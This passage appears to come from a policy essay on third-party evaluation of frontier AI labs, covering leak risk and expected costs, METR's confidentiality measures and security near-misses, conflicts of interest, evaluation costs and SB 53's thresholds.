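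Still, rivals would learn something from a figure like this about how capable a lab's models are, but not how the lab made them that capable. A lab would therefore give up much less by publishing the figure than by publishing its method.

The labs would also need somebody to check the numbers. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, and a model that has already seen the text will score too well. An evaluator could test each lab's model on a secret text, using the lab's own servers, and publish only the scores. This is similar to Shevlane's idea of sending a developer a program to run.

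A much more radical proposal would have rivals share their methods too. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a deal between the United States and China. Each country would see all of the other's AI research, including training code and designs, and the two would discuss banning whatever looked dangerous. Sharing a method speeds up a race when everyone is free to use it, but the two sides have to know about a method before they can agree not to use it.

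### Leaks and cost

Companies reasonably fear leaks. If two weeks of lead were worth $50 million, as in the earlier example, and an evaluation had a 1% chance of leaking information that gave away that lead, the expected loss would be $500,000. Twenty such evaluations would raise it to about $10 million. A company would therefore prefer one or two trusted evaluators to a long list, or to a committee of politicians.

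Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see the model's output (METR, 2026). But METR reported that in March attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake (METR, 2026). The second attempt failed, and METR believes nobody got sensitive information in either case, but it called both near-misses.

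Outside evaluators can also carry a lab's secrets to a new job without stealing anything. METR disclosed that, while it was working with Anthropic, one member of its team discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A researcher who evaluates one lab and then joins another would worry the first lab more. But labs already face this risk from their own staff, who know far more and often leave for competitors.

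The direct cost of an evaluation seems small for a company of Anthropic's size. METR's team spent about 27 person-weeks, and Anthropic paid for its own staff's time and some use of its models. New duties could burden small developers more, and Amodei has warned that overly prescriptive laws can turn into "safety theater." To limit that burden, SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 would have reached only about a fifth of that compute threshold, according to estimates from the 2023 leak.
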